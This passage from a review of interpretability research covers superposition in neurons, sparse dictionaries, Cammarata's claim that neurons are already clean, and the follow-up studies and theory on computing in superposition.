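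Their remedy makes blocks with similar directions compete, so that one eventually takes over the whole feature. This raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 percent. Block size can also create entanglement, since a three-dimensional block sometimes merged up to three unrelated straight features. They tried dictionaries with mixed block sizes, but these failed to match the sizes to the features. In real vision models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were still spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses labelled image regions to guide training, and so tries to narrow this gap between what blocks can represent and what they learn.

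### Clusters of latents

Structure can also appear among latents that don't share a curve. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B at three scales. At the smallest, they looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise among the latents. They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words, where irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the shapes. Removing these properties made the parallelograms much clearer, but some improvement was likely because their method looks for directions that separate known relationships.

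At the middle scale, Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 latents by how often they fired in the same 256-token stretch of text, without using the latents' directions. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group mostly split into dialogue and scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. To check this, the researchers measured how well the groups matched clusters based on direction, then repeated the comparison with shuffled cluster labels and, separately, with random directions. The real match was 954 standard deviations above the first control and 74 above the second.

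The controls rule out chance, but they don't show that the model caused the pattern. The dictionary averaged only 41 active latents, far below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 for this model, so latents that fire together might point in similar directions partly because the dictionary mixed them. Running the same analysis on a randomised network would be a stricter control.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared all the latent directions with a cloud of random points spread equally in every direction. The latents varied much more along some axes than others, especially in the middle layers. The random cloud is a weak baseline, since almost any organised set of directions would differ from it. Groups of latents can also be interpretable, so Li and colleagues ask whether latents have a right scale of analysis. Their groups don't settle this, since the researchers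 chose how many to make.

### One direction, four behaviours

Blocks and clusters combine directions into larger units, but even a single direction may not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He used gradient descent to train one vector that produced four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, when he added it at four different strengths.

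If a direction represented one feature, adding more of it should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced their own behaviour but whose sum produced an unrelated third. If each vector represented a feature, the sum should have produced both behaviours. A direction's label at one strength therefore doesn't always predict how the model will respond to it, which matters for anyone who wants to control a model by increasing or decreasing a latent's activation.

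Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, and a model may never produce such activations by itself. He argues in reply that trained vectors steer better than those from averages or sparse autoencoders, and that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector. This is a fair reply about steering, but the experiments don't show that the model itself uses one direction to store four concepts. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

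The result makes activation strength more important to the choice of scale. The Titanic neuron's subject seemed broader when researchers counted its weaker activations, whereas Hewitt's vector has entirely different effects at different strengths. To describe an intervention fully, researchers therefore need to give the direction, the range of strengths they tested, and the other directions that were active at the time.

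## Whether single neurons are as mixed as they looked

Researchers built dictionaries, blocks and clusters because single neurons looked too mixed to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who also co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had never been badly mixed. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its claim as a working hypothesis. Over the next six weeks, two groups published studies supporting neurons as units of analysis, and two posts raised objections.

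### A second look at the cat and the car

Cammarata now thinks that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a sharp V shape opening outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate the neuron strongly, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had ruled out a shared property because their generated images showed whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts. But the program that generates such images will use any shortcut that makes the neuron fire. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the essay, that the program tends to add whiskers and fur because the training photographs contain so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team therefore forced the program to follow the activations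 that real photographs produce. They also found that round faces, balls and wheels suppressed the neuron most.

The response to flames is good evidence for the V-shape reading, because flames lack the distinctive parts of cats and cars. It is less clear how a V shape explains the response to cat legs, which Olah and colleagues also listed as a trigger. The neuron looks less mixed partly because "V shape" is a broader concept than "cat" or "car", much as "something underwater" covered both turtles and divers.

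Cammarata also withdraws an example of superposition from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The team reportedly traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps to classify both cars and dogs.

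This was the only such circuit Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. If the new reading is right, a prominent example from a real network is no longer evidence of superposition. InceptionV1 could still have superposition, because a feature can be recoverable from a layer even if no later neuron uses it.

### Smaller networks, broader concepts

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made standard improvements to the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 reports about 99 percent for ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. If a network of the same size can have interpretable neurons, a shortage of neurons cannot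 by itself explain why the original network had so few.

The last layer may be an easy place to find clean neurons, though, because it feeds directly into the classifier and its neurons can specialise in particular kinds of object. Cammarata says the improved network is broadly legible in its other layers too, but when he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy.

In the improved networks, which covered a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. InceptionV1 has no residual connections there that would let information bypass the layer. One of the ten neurons responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered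 several kinds of round shape.

Cammarata takes superposition to predict that such a squeeze would push unrelated features into the same neurons. The toy models of superposition predict that networks overlap features only when the features are rare, but curves appear in most photographs. When features are correlated, a network can also place related ones close together, as in the experiments on words by Prieto and colleagues. The result from layer 3b is therefore evidence against arbitrary packing of common shapes, but a layer full of rare, unrelated objects would be a harder test. The 300-fold series comes closer to that test because even its smallest networks needed neurons for cars and other objects.

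An earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), found that units in newer or larger vision models were no easier to interpret. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units from nine networks with between 7 million and 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With real photographs, they were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant, and ConvNeXt did worse than InceptionV1.

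More accurate networks were no easier to interpret either, whereas Cammarata reportedly told readers that better models are easier to understand. The studies measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues chose layers at random and included the outputs of normalisation layers and skip connections, while the 99 percent figures are for last layers. Their participants also saw only images, whereas Cammarata's team could trace a neuron's connections. The earlier result is still a reason not to assume that neurons in the rest of ConvNeXt are as easy to interpret as those in its last layer.

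### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one thing, then also to something related, and later to something related to that. For example, one language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw it respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think it was mixing unrelated things.

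This neuron could still count as polysemantic under the formal definition from Barez and colleagues, because it responds to a pair of letters and to a phrase about home repairs, which many people would call distinct concepts. Others might accept "diy and things connected with it" as one concept. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on this choice and cares more about why things share a neuron. Knowing that a neuron responds to "diy" helps narrow down its other triggers if neurons grow by association, but is almost no help if networks pack features arbitrarily.

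A chain of associations can connect almost anything. In one of 高's examples, the chain for a single neuron runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. A human or an AI agent who has to find a link between a neuron's triggers will often find one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns about this kind of error. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The researchers point out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and they recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives. Here, one could combine the triggers of two unrelated neurons, present them as a single neuron, and see how often an agent still finds an explanation that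 connects them.

The order in which a neuron acquires its triggers is better evidence, because an explanation invented afterwards wouldn't necessarily match it. Recursive generalization predicts that "diy" comes before "do it yourself", whereas accidental sharing at the start of training would produce unrelated triggers early on. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1. His observations support recursive generalization but don't show what share of mixed neurons arose this way.

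### From 1.7 to 90 percent

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

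A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, including Qwen's, the activation is

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where h is the vector the MLP reads, and g and u are two directions the neuron has learned. The SiLU function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. The first factor therefore acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · h decides whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it.

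Counting poles separately can make neurons look less mixed than they are. If a neuron fired positively for dogs and negatively for tax law, each pole would respond to one subject, but in the toy models, two unrelated features in opposite directions on one dimension are the simplest case of superposition. The poles of the cat and car neuron are more closely related, since V shapes and round shapes are roughly opposites. The 90 percent figure doesn't measure how often the two poles of a language-model neuron are similarly related.

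Cammarata contrasts the estimate with two results from 2023. In Bricken and colleagues' blind rating, the median score for neurons was 0. The GPT-2 project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

These numbers can't be compared directly, as DeepTech深科技 also notes, because the models, tools and standards were all different. The GPT-2 project required an explanation to capture more than half of the variance, so a neuron with one main function can still fail the test if its weaker activations vary for other reasons. The 2023 tools mainly summarised examples, while the 2026 agents also form hypotheses, trace connections and run experiments. Researchers could separate these effects by running the new agents on GPT-2 or by scoring Qwen's neurons with the old rule.

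Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It depends on how weak activations are treated, how deep the layer is and what counts as "one thing", such as whether related idioms in two languages count as one. He included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. When he examined small sets of neurons more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is easier to meet than having one main job, because the "iy" neuron would also meet it.

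### What descriptions can predict

Goodfire's companion paper, published on 10 November, reports more detailed tests of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and a shared expert runs on every token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of the chosen experts' activations matter. For each token and layer, they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens would fall by about 6 percent.

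This shows that most of the model's performance comes from a small share of its activations, which makes it more practical to study strong firings alone. But it is weak evidence about whether those firings are mixed, because superposition also works best when few features are active. Bricken and colleagues found mixed neurons even in the models they limited to one active neuron at a time.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong firing of a neuron and which later neurons used the output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Texts on different subjects can belong to one mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few modes, and some were genuinely polysemantic.

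Weighting a neuron's modes by their effect is reasonable for explaining a model's usual behaviour, but it makes rare modes easy to overlook. One neuron, for instance, responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A similar exception in a neuron that appeared to track deception could be important even if it is rare.

Agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

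- **Detection:** a language model had to decide from the description whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random passages.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real values. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
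- **Writing:** agents used the description to write new text, which could make the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it sounds, because a random passage probably has nothing to do with Colorado and even a vague description can rule it out. DeepTech深科技 reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay. For each of 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents wrote passages that should activate the neuron and near misses on similar subjects that should not. Where the description could be tested, 76 percent of the intended passages activated the neuron strongly, compared with 11 percent of the near misses.

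Writing text from a description tests only whether the things it names activate the neuron. The description "Colorado" would pass for a neuron that also responds to tax law. Detection can reveal missing triggers only if the test passages include them. The simulation result is the most informative of the three because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description explains. The remaining 27 percent could come from missing triggers or from correct triggers with the wrong strengths.

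### What a neuron writes

These tests mostly start from what makes a neuron fire. On 23 November, Shone (Anthropic Fellows Program) and Dunlap (Anthropic) published a study that starts instead from the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream.

They read this vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, treats an intermediate vector as if it were already the model's final one, which often fails in early layers. The J-lens instead measures an activation's average effect on what the model outputs now and later, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains. Let h be the residual vector at some layer and y the model's scores for all possible next tokens. The derivative ∂y/∂h shows how a small change in h would change each score. Averaging it over many contexts gives a fixed matrix

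J = E[∂y/∂h].

If a neuron's output vector is w, then Jw contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the tokens with the highest numbers. A negative activation reverses the signs, so the neuron promotes the tokens with the lowest numbers instead.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about a password cracker and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. Its output promotes the token "John" in both cases, because the password cracker is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is traditionally attributed to John. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

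Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Cammarata describes a related mistake with the Titanic neuron. Some of its apparently unrelated triggers were places where the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

The 1 percent figure measures something narrower than the earlier studies did. A neuron always writes the same vector, apart from its strength and sign, so it no longer counts as mixed just because varied texts activate it. It can still count as mixed if its vector promotes two unrelated concepts together. Reading the vector through the vocabulary also merges different meanings of the same word. The two Johns are one token, but a model has to distinguish them to go on writing about either one.

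The result shows that a neuron can respond to a confusing variety of text and still have a simple effect. This fits poorly with the idea that every neuron writes a jumble of unrelated features. However, the J-lens is an approximation, and it shows only effects on the model's choice of tokens. It could miss mixing in a vector that mainly carries information for later layers to process.

Shone and Dunlap also revisited two other arguments against analyzing single neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also confirmed that making a model answer a factual question incorrectly usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still follow how the model recalled it.

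In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for practical tasks. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. Neurons are therefore useful units, and they need no training of their own. But if they were the network's one correct set of units, we might expect them to detect harmful text better than a trained classifier does.

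### Neurons compared with dictionaries

Earlier work had questioned whether dictionaries give simpler explanations than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the sets of components that together produce a particular output, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, so explaining an output with neurons need not require more components. inneratom-ai credits this line of work to the research group Transluce, which had shown in November 2025 that neuron circuits could be small and faithful to the model's behaviour.

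This weakens one reason for using dictionaries, since their main appeal was a short list of active parts. It doesn't show whether neurons or latents are easier to understand. If each neuron takes a page to describe, a circuit of 50 neurons is no easier to read than one of 50 latents.

According to 高, Cammarata also found that the latents of sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Bricken and colleagues found latents much easier to interpret than neurons. Both findings can be true, because they come from different networks and a latent can respond broadly but still be easy to name. A latent's breadth also depends on the dictionary's width, as the splitting of the "San Francisco" latent showed, so comparing latents with neurons at a single width has limited value.

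### More neurons for every token

All the sparsity results in Goodfire's companion paper come from one model. On 28 November, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* used that paper's 2.9 percent rise in loss as the limit for 23 open models. Of these, 17 are dense, meaning that they run the whole MLP on every token.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

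| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The total number of neurons in the Gemma models grew 36-fold, while the share they needed fell by less than half. Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma model would therefore require considering about 286,000 activations, even if each neuron had a clear meaning.

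If the 1 percent figure from Shone and Dunlap applied to all the neurons a model needs, a model that needs 100,000 neurons per token would have up to 1,000 mixed contributions for every token. The true number could be quite different, since their sample may not represent all those neurons.

The study measures how many neurons are needed, so it doesn't show that neurons become more mixed as models grow, despite its title. A larger model might need more neurons because each one is more specific, as Cammarata's account would suggest. Part of the increase may also come from the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of a 2.9 percent rise allows them a smaller absolute increase.

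inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire had tested. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched and not counted it. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. If researchers rank all the neurons together and remove the weakest wherever they are, the model needs 12 percent. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2 percent figure suggests.

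An expert's neurons can look selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, simply because the router sends that expert only certain tokens. If a router sent one expert only French text, every neuron in that expert would appear to respond only to French, however it would respond to other text.

To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from how the tokens are sorted. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Qwen model from Goodfire's paper, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not apply there. The result also can't explain Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

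A study that tests the 90 percent estimate directly is still to come. inneratom-ai has announced one in which researchers will label individual neurons.

### Which text and which activations

A neuron that seems to respond to a single feature on ordinary text may respond to something else on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's results depend heavily on the documents used to obtain them. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so an explanation should also hold in unfamiliar cases. A simple test is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a person could by reading the prompt.

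The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words and phrases
- glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

The author gives no evidence that descriptions fail on such text, but the objection applies to most of the results above. An average loss can hide large errors on rare inputs, and agents that search a corpus for a neuron's triggers can't find triggers that the corpus doesn't contain. Having agents write new text helps, but an agent that starts from a description will mostly try inputs that the description already covers.

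The choice of activation cutoff causes a similar problem. Researchers commonly define "strong" activations as either a top percentage of all activations or everything above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. Suppose a million tokens of text contain 100 that refer to the *Titanic*. A cutoff at the 97th percentile keeps the 30,000 strongest activations of the Titanic neuron. At least 29,900 of them have nothing to do with the ship, so the neuron looks mixed. A cutoff at half the maximum might keep only the 100, and the same neuron would then look specific to the *Titanic*.

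The percentile rule causes no such trouble for a neuron that fires on commas, since a million tokens contain tens of thousands of commas. Using the same percentile for every neuron therefore makes neurons for rare concepts look more mixed than neurons for common ones. Cammarata is wary of standard cutoffs and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range of activation. That is sensible for describing one neuron, but it gives researchers more freedom when they count how many neurons are clean.

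Strong activations also make units in vision models look easier to understand than they are. Zimmermann and colleagues obtained their scores of about 80 percent with the images that activated a unit most and least, and the scores fell sharply when they used less extreme images. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but could not predict its response to ordinary ones.

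How much this matters depends on how much the network relies on its weaker activations. In Goodfire's Qwen model, removing most of them did little harm on average, which supports judging neurons by their strong firings. But among the dense models in the 23-model study, even the largest Gemma needed more than a fifth of its neurons per token, and the smallest needed well over a third. A high cutoff would leave out activations that those models' predictions depend on.

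## Where in the network overlap occurs

Even if nearly every MLP neuron had one meaning, other parts of the same network could still be in superposition. The residual stream is usually narrower than a single MLP layer. For example, one small language model that Goodfire has studied has a stream of 768 dimensions and four MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. Each of its 12,288 neurons writes a vector to the stream, and these vectors have to overlap because there are 16 of them for every dimension.

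The residual stream only has to carry a feature until a later layer uses it, while an MLP has to produce new features, such as "Michael Jordan" from "Michael" and "Jordan". Overlap can also occur in the weights, because two unrelated features can end up connected by accident if both pass through a narrow stream.

### Computing takes more room than storing

A layer can store exponentially many sparse features relative to its width, but Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing new features takes far more room than storing them. In Shi and colleagues' version, the inputs are on/off features, with at most two on at once. The network must output a list of d′ ANDs, each on only when both its inputs are on. One architecture must be able to produce the list in any order, given suitable weights.

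The lower limit comes from counting. There are d′! possible orders, so the weights must carry roughly log₂(d′!) bits, which is of order d′ log d′. A network with a fixed number of m × m matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight carries only about m² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order

√(d′ log d′).

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that does the task with a width of order √d′ log d′, which is close to the limit. Storing the same d′ outputs takes a width of only order log d′.

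For a million ANDs, specifying the order of the list takes about 18.5 million bits. A square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need a width of at least 1,520 to hold them. This is much wider than storage requires, but it still allows hundreds of computed features per neuron, so the theorem doesn't rule out superposition in MLPs. The theorem also applies to a whole family of tasks, and a network that needs only one particular list might need less width. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a single layer can make *every* pairwise AND of d inputs readable with a width of order log⁸ d. But for a million inputs, log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion, which is too large to be informative about networks of realistic size.

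### Why noise builds up

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe how neurons can share this work. To compute "x₃ and x₆", a network connects both inputs to the same small group of neurons, which they call a code. Each neuron in the group computes

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1),

which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of these neurons also belongs to the code for "x₂ and x₄". It then receives all four inputs, and it fires when x₂ and x₃ are on, although neither AND is true. If each code has ten neurons and the readout averages them, this adds a false 0.1 to both readouts.

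Adler and colleagues found such codes in small networks trained on logical formulas. When the formulas became too large, the codes no longer fit in the network, and its accuracy fell sharply.

An error of 0.1 does little harm in a single layer, because a threshold can remove it. In a deep network, the next layer takes the error as input and adds its own. If each of 36 layers adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 and passes on the earlier errors unchanged, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.3. If every error were 0.05 with the same sign, the total would be 1.8, which is larger than the signal of a feature at strength 1.

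A network can stop the build-up by rounding. The function

2 ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ¾)

gives 0 for any x below ¼ and 1 for any x above ¾. But it uses two neurons, so rounding every feature separately would cancel the saving from packing. The design by Hänni and colleagues rounds features in shared neurons instead, and alternates layers that compute with layers that correct errors, which doubles the depth. Adler and Shavit's design avoids accumulated errors when at most two inputs are on. Allowing k inputs multiplies its width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ log d, and k·2ᵏ is already 10,240 for k = 10. Rounding also destroys information about how strongly a feature is present.

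### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

These designs show what weights could do, but researchers disagree about whether training produces anything similar. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a toy model with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that the neurons were computing in superposition. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation".

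Bhagat and colleagues disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The toy model embedded its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions and had a residual connection around the neurons. They showed that this is equivalent to training a plain network on the target

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the outputs for the others. When they removed M, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that had already trained with it. The network had lowered its loss by fitting the unintended mixing term.

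Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well.

For example, suppose a network can either get one function right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so squared error is lower when the network ignores one function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so the fourth-power error is lower when the network spreads the error across both. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same even spread with every power above 2 that they tried, the lowest being 2.5.

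In the trained network, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's activations onto another input's neurons switched the largest output to the second input in every pair tested. Replacing the weights with a simple formula that has three adjustable numbers, plus the list of which neurons serve which input, raised the loss by only 13 percent. By comparison, ignoring half of the functions gives a loss 28 times that of the trained network.

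This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition. The outputs are imperfect because the network shrinks the active ones to limit leaks into the inactive ones. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, where a perfect ReLU would have a slope of 1. But language models aren't trained on the fourth power of the error, so it isn't clear that they would learn the same solution. Elhage and colleagues had found shared neurons in a toy network trained with squared error to compute absolute values, so whether neurons are shared depends on the task as well as the loss.

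### A packed stream and unpacked neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained networks that are working at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

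1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.
4. A decomposition of one model's weights found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The theory supports the first reason, but it shows only that noise is a serious problem, not that networks can't solve it. The second reason is the most secure, because a narrow stream that serves every layer has to carry overlapping vectors. This explains the overlap in the stream, but a network could also benefit from overlap in its neurons.

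Some evidence counts against the third reason. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models in another study and found signs that the models correct errors in specific features. If so, at least some correction is worth the resources it uses. But a model with a packed stream and clean neurons would also benefit from correcting errors in the stream, so this doesn't show that the neurons are packed.

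### Counting the working parts

Linsefors's fourth reason rests on a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced. Linsefors is one of its co-authors. VPD divides a network's weights rather than its activations. It writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

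where part c reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c. A separate network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down, so that few parts count as important at once. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant parts are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

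Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the small model with the 768-dimensional stream. Of the 38,912 parts they made available, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. As Linsefors says, the number in use is lower than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, even though it includes parts in the attention layers. The second layer has 848 parts in use, 386 of them in attention, which leaves about 460 in an MLP with 3,072 neurons.

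The number of parts in use is more informative than the number of latents, which researchers choose. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. In transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, larger versions used more latents. VPD avoids splitting parts into narrower ones because a redundant narrow part would spoil the output whenever it was switched on in the wrong place.

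The count may still be too low. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the important parts, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute. The missing performance could include many rare computations, which superposition would pack most easily. The second MLP also has only about 460 parts, while an exact copy of just one of its matrices would normally need 768. The decomposition therefore leaves out some of the weights, which the model may or may not use.

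A low count is evidence that this model doesn't compute more things than it has neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron serves only one part. One part can spread over hundreds of neurons, and many parts can share a neuron, just as "dog" and "car" shared two neurons without superposition.

### More facts than neurons

Linsefors also considers the objection that language models can store more facts than they have neurons, which would be impossible if every fact needed its own neuron. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models stored F facts using on the order of F log F parameters, the best possible rate. The number of facts therefore grows with the number of weights, and each neuron has many weights.

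In Goodfire's small model, each MLP neuron has 1,536 weights, and the MLPs have about 18.9 million in total. If storing F facts took exactly F log₂ F weights, the MLPs could store about 950,000 facts, or 77 per neuron. The true constant could be quite different from 1, but it would have to be much larger for the MLPs to store fewer facts than they have neurons.

Garcia and colleagues also show how an MLP could store facts at this rate. They calculate its weights without training by treating it as a Hebbian memory, in which each new fact slightly changes the same weights. This is probably the best reply to Linsefors, because it shows that an MLP can hold many facts per neuron and still recall them inside a transformer, though it doesn't show that trained models store facts this way.

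Facts can also outnumber neurons when every neuron has one meaning. If a layer has 20 such neurons and recalls each fact with a different combination of three, it can recall up to 1,140 facts. These facts overlap in the layer's 20 dimensions if each one counts as a feature, but there is no overlap if the features are the 20 meanings, since each has its own neuron. Both descriptions are accurate, so part of the disagreement about MLPs is about which concepts to count as features.

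If the neurons are clean, facts that share a neuron should also share a meaning, whereas arbitrary packing would put unrelated facts together. In their work on fact recall, Shone and Dunlap found that the concepts sharing a neuron were mostly related, which supports the clean-neuron account. But a model stores a very large number of facts, and nobody has shown that clean neurons are enough for all of them, especially the rare ones.

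### Overlap at the end of the stream

The evidence for packing is stronger in the residual stream, at least at its end. A model makes its predictions by comparing the final residual vector with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. There are far more tokens than dimensions, so these directions have to overlap.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore asked whether this overlap could explain why wider models have a lower loss. They used a version of the earlier toy model in which some features are more common than others. By changing the weight decay, they could make the network represent either only the most common features (weak superposition) or nearly all features, with overlapping directions (strong superposition).

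In the weak case, the loss comes from the features the network drops. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. With α = 1.5, the network has to be four times as wide to halve its loss.

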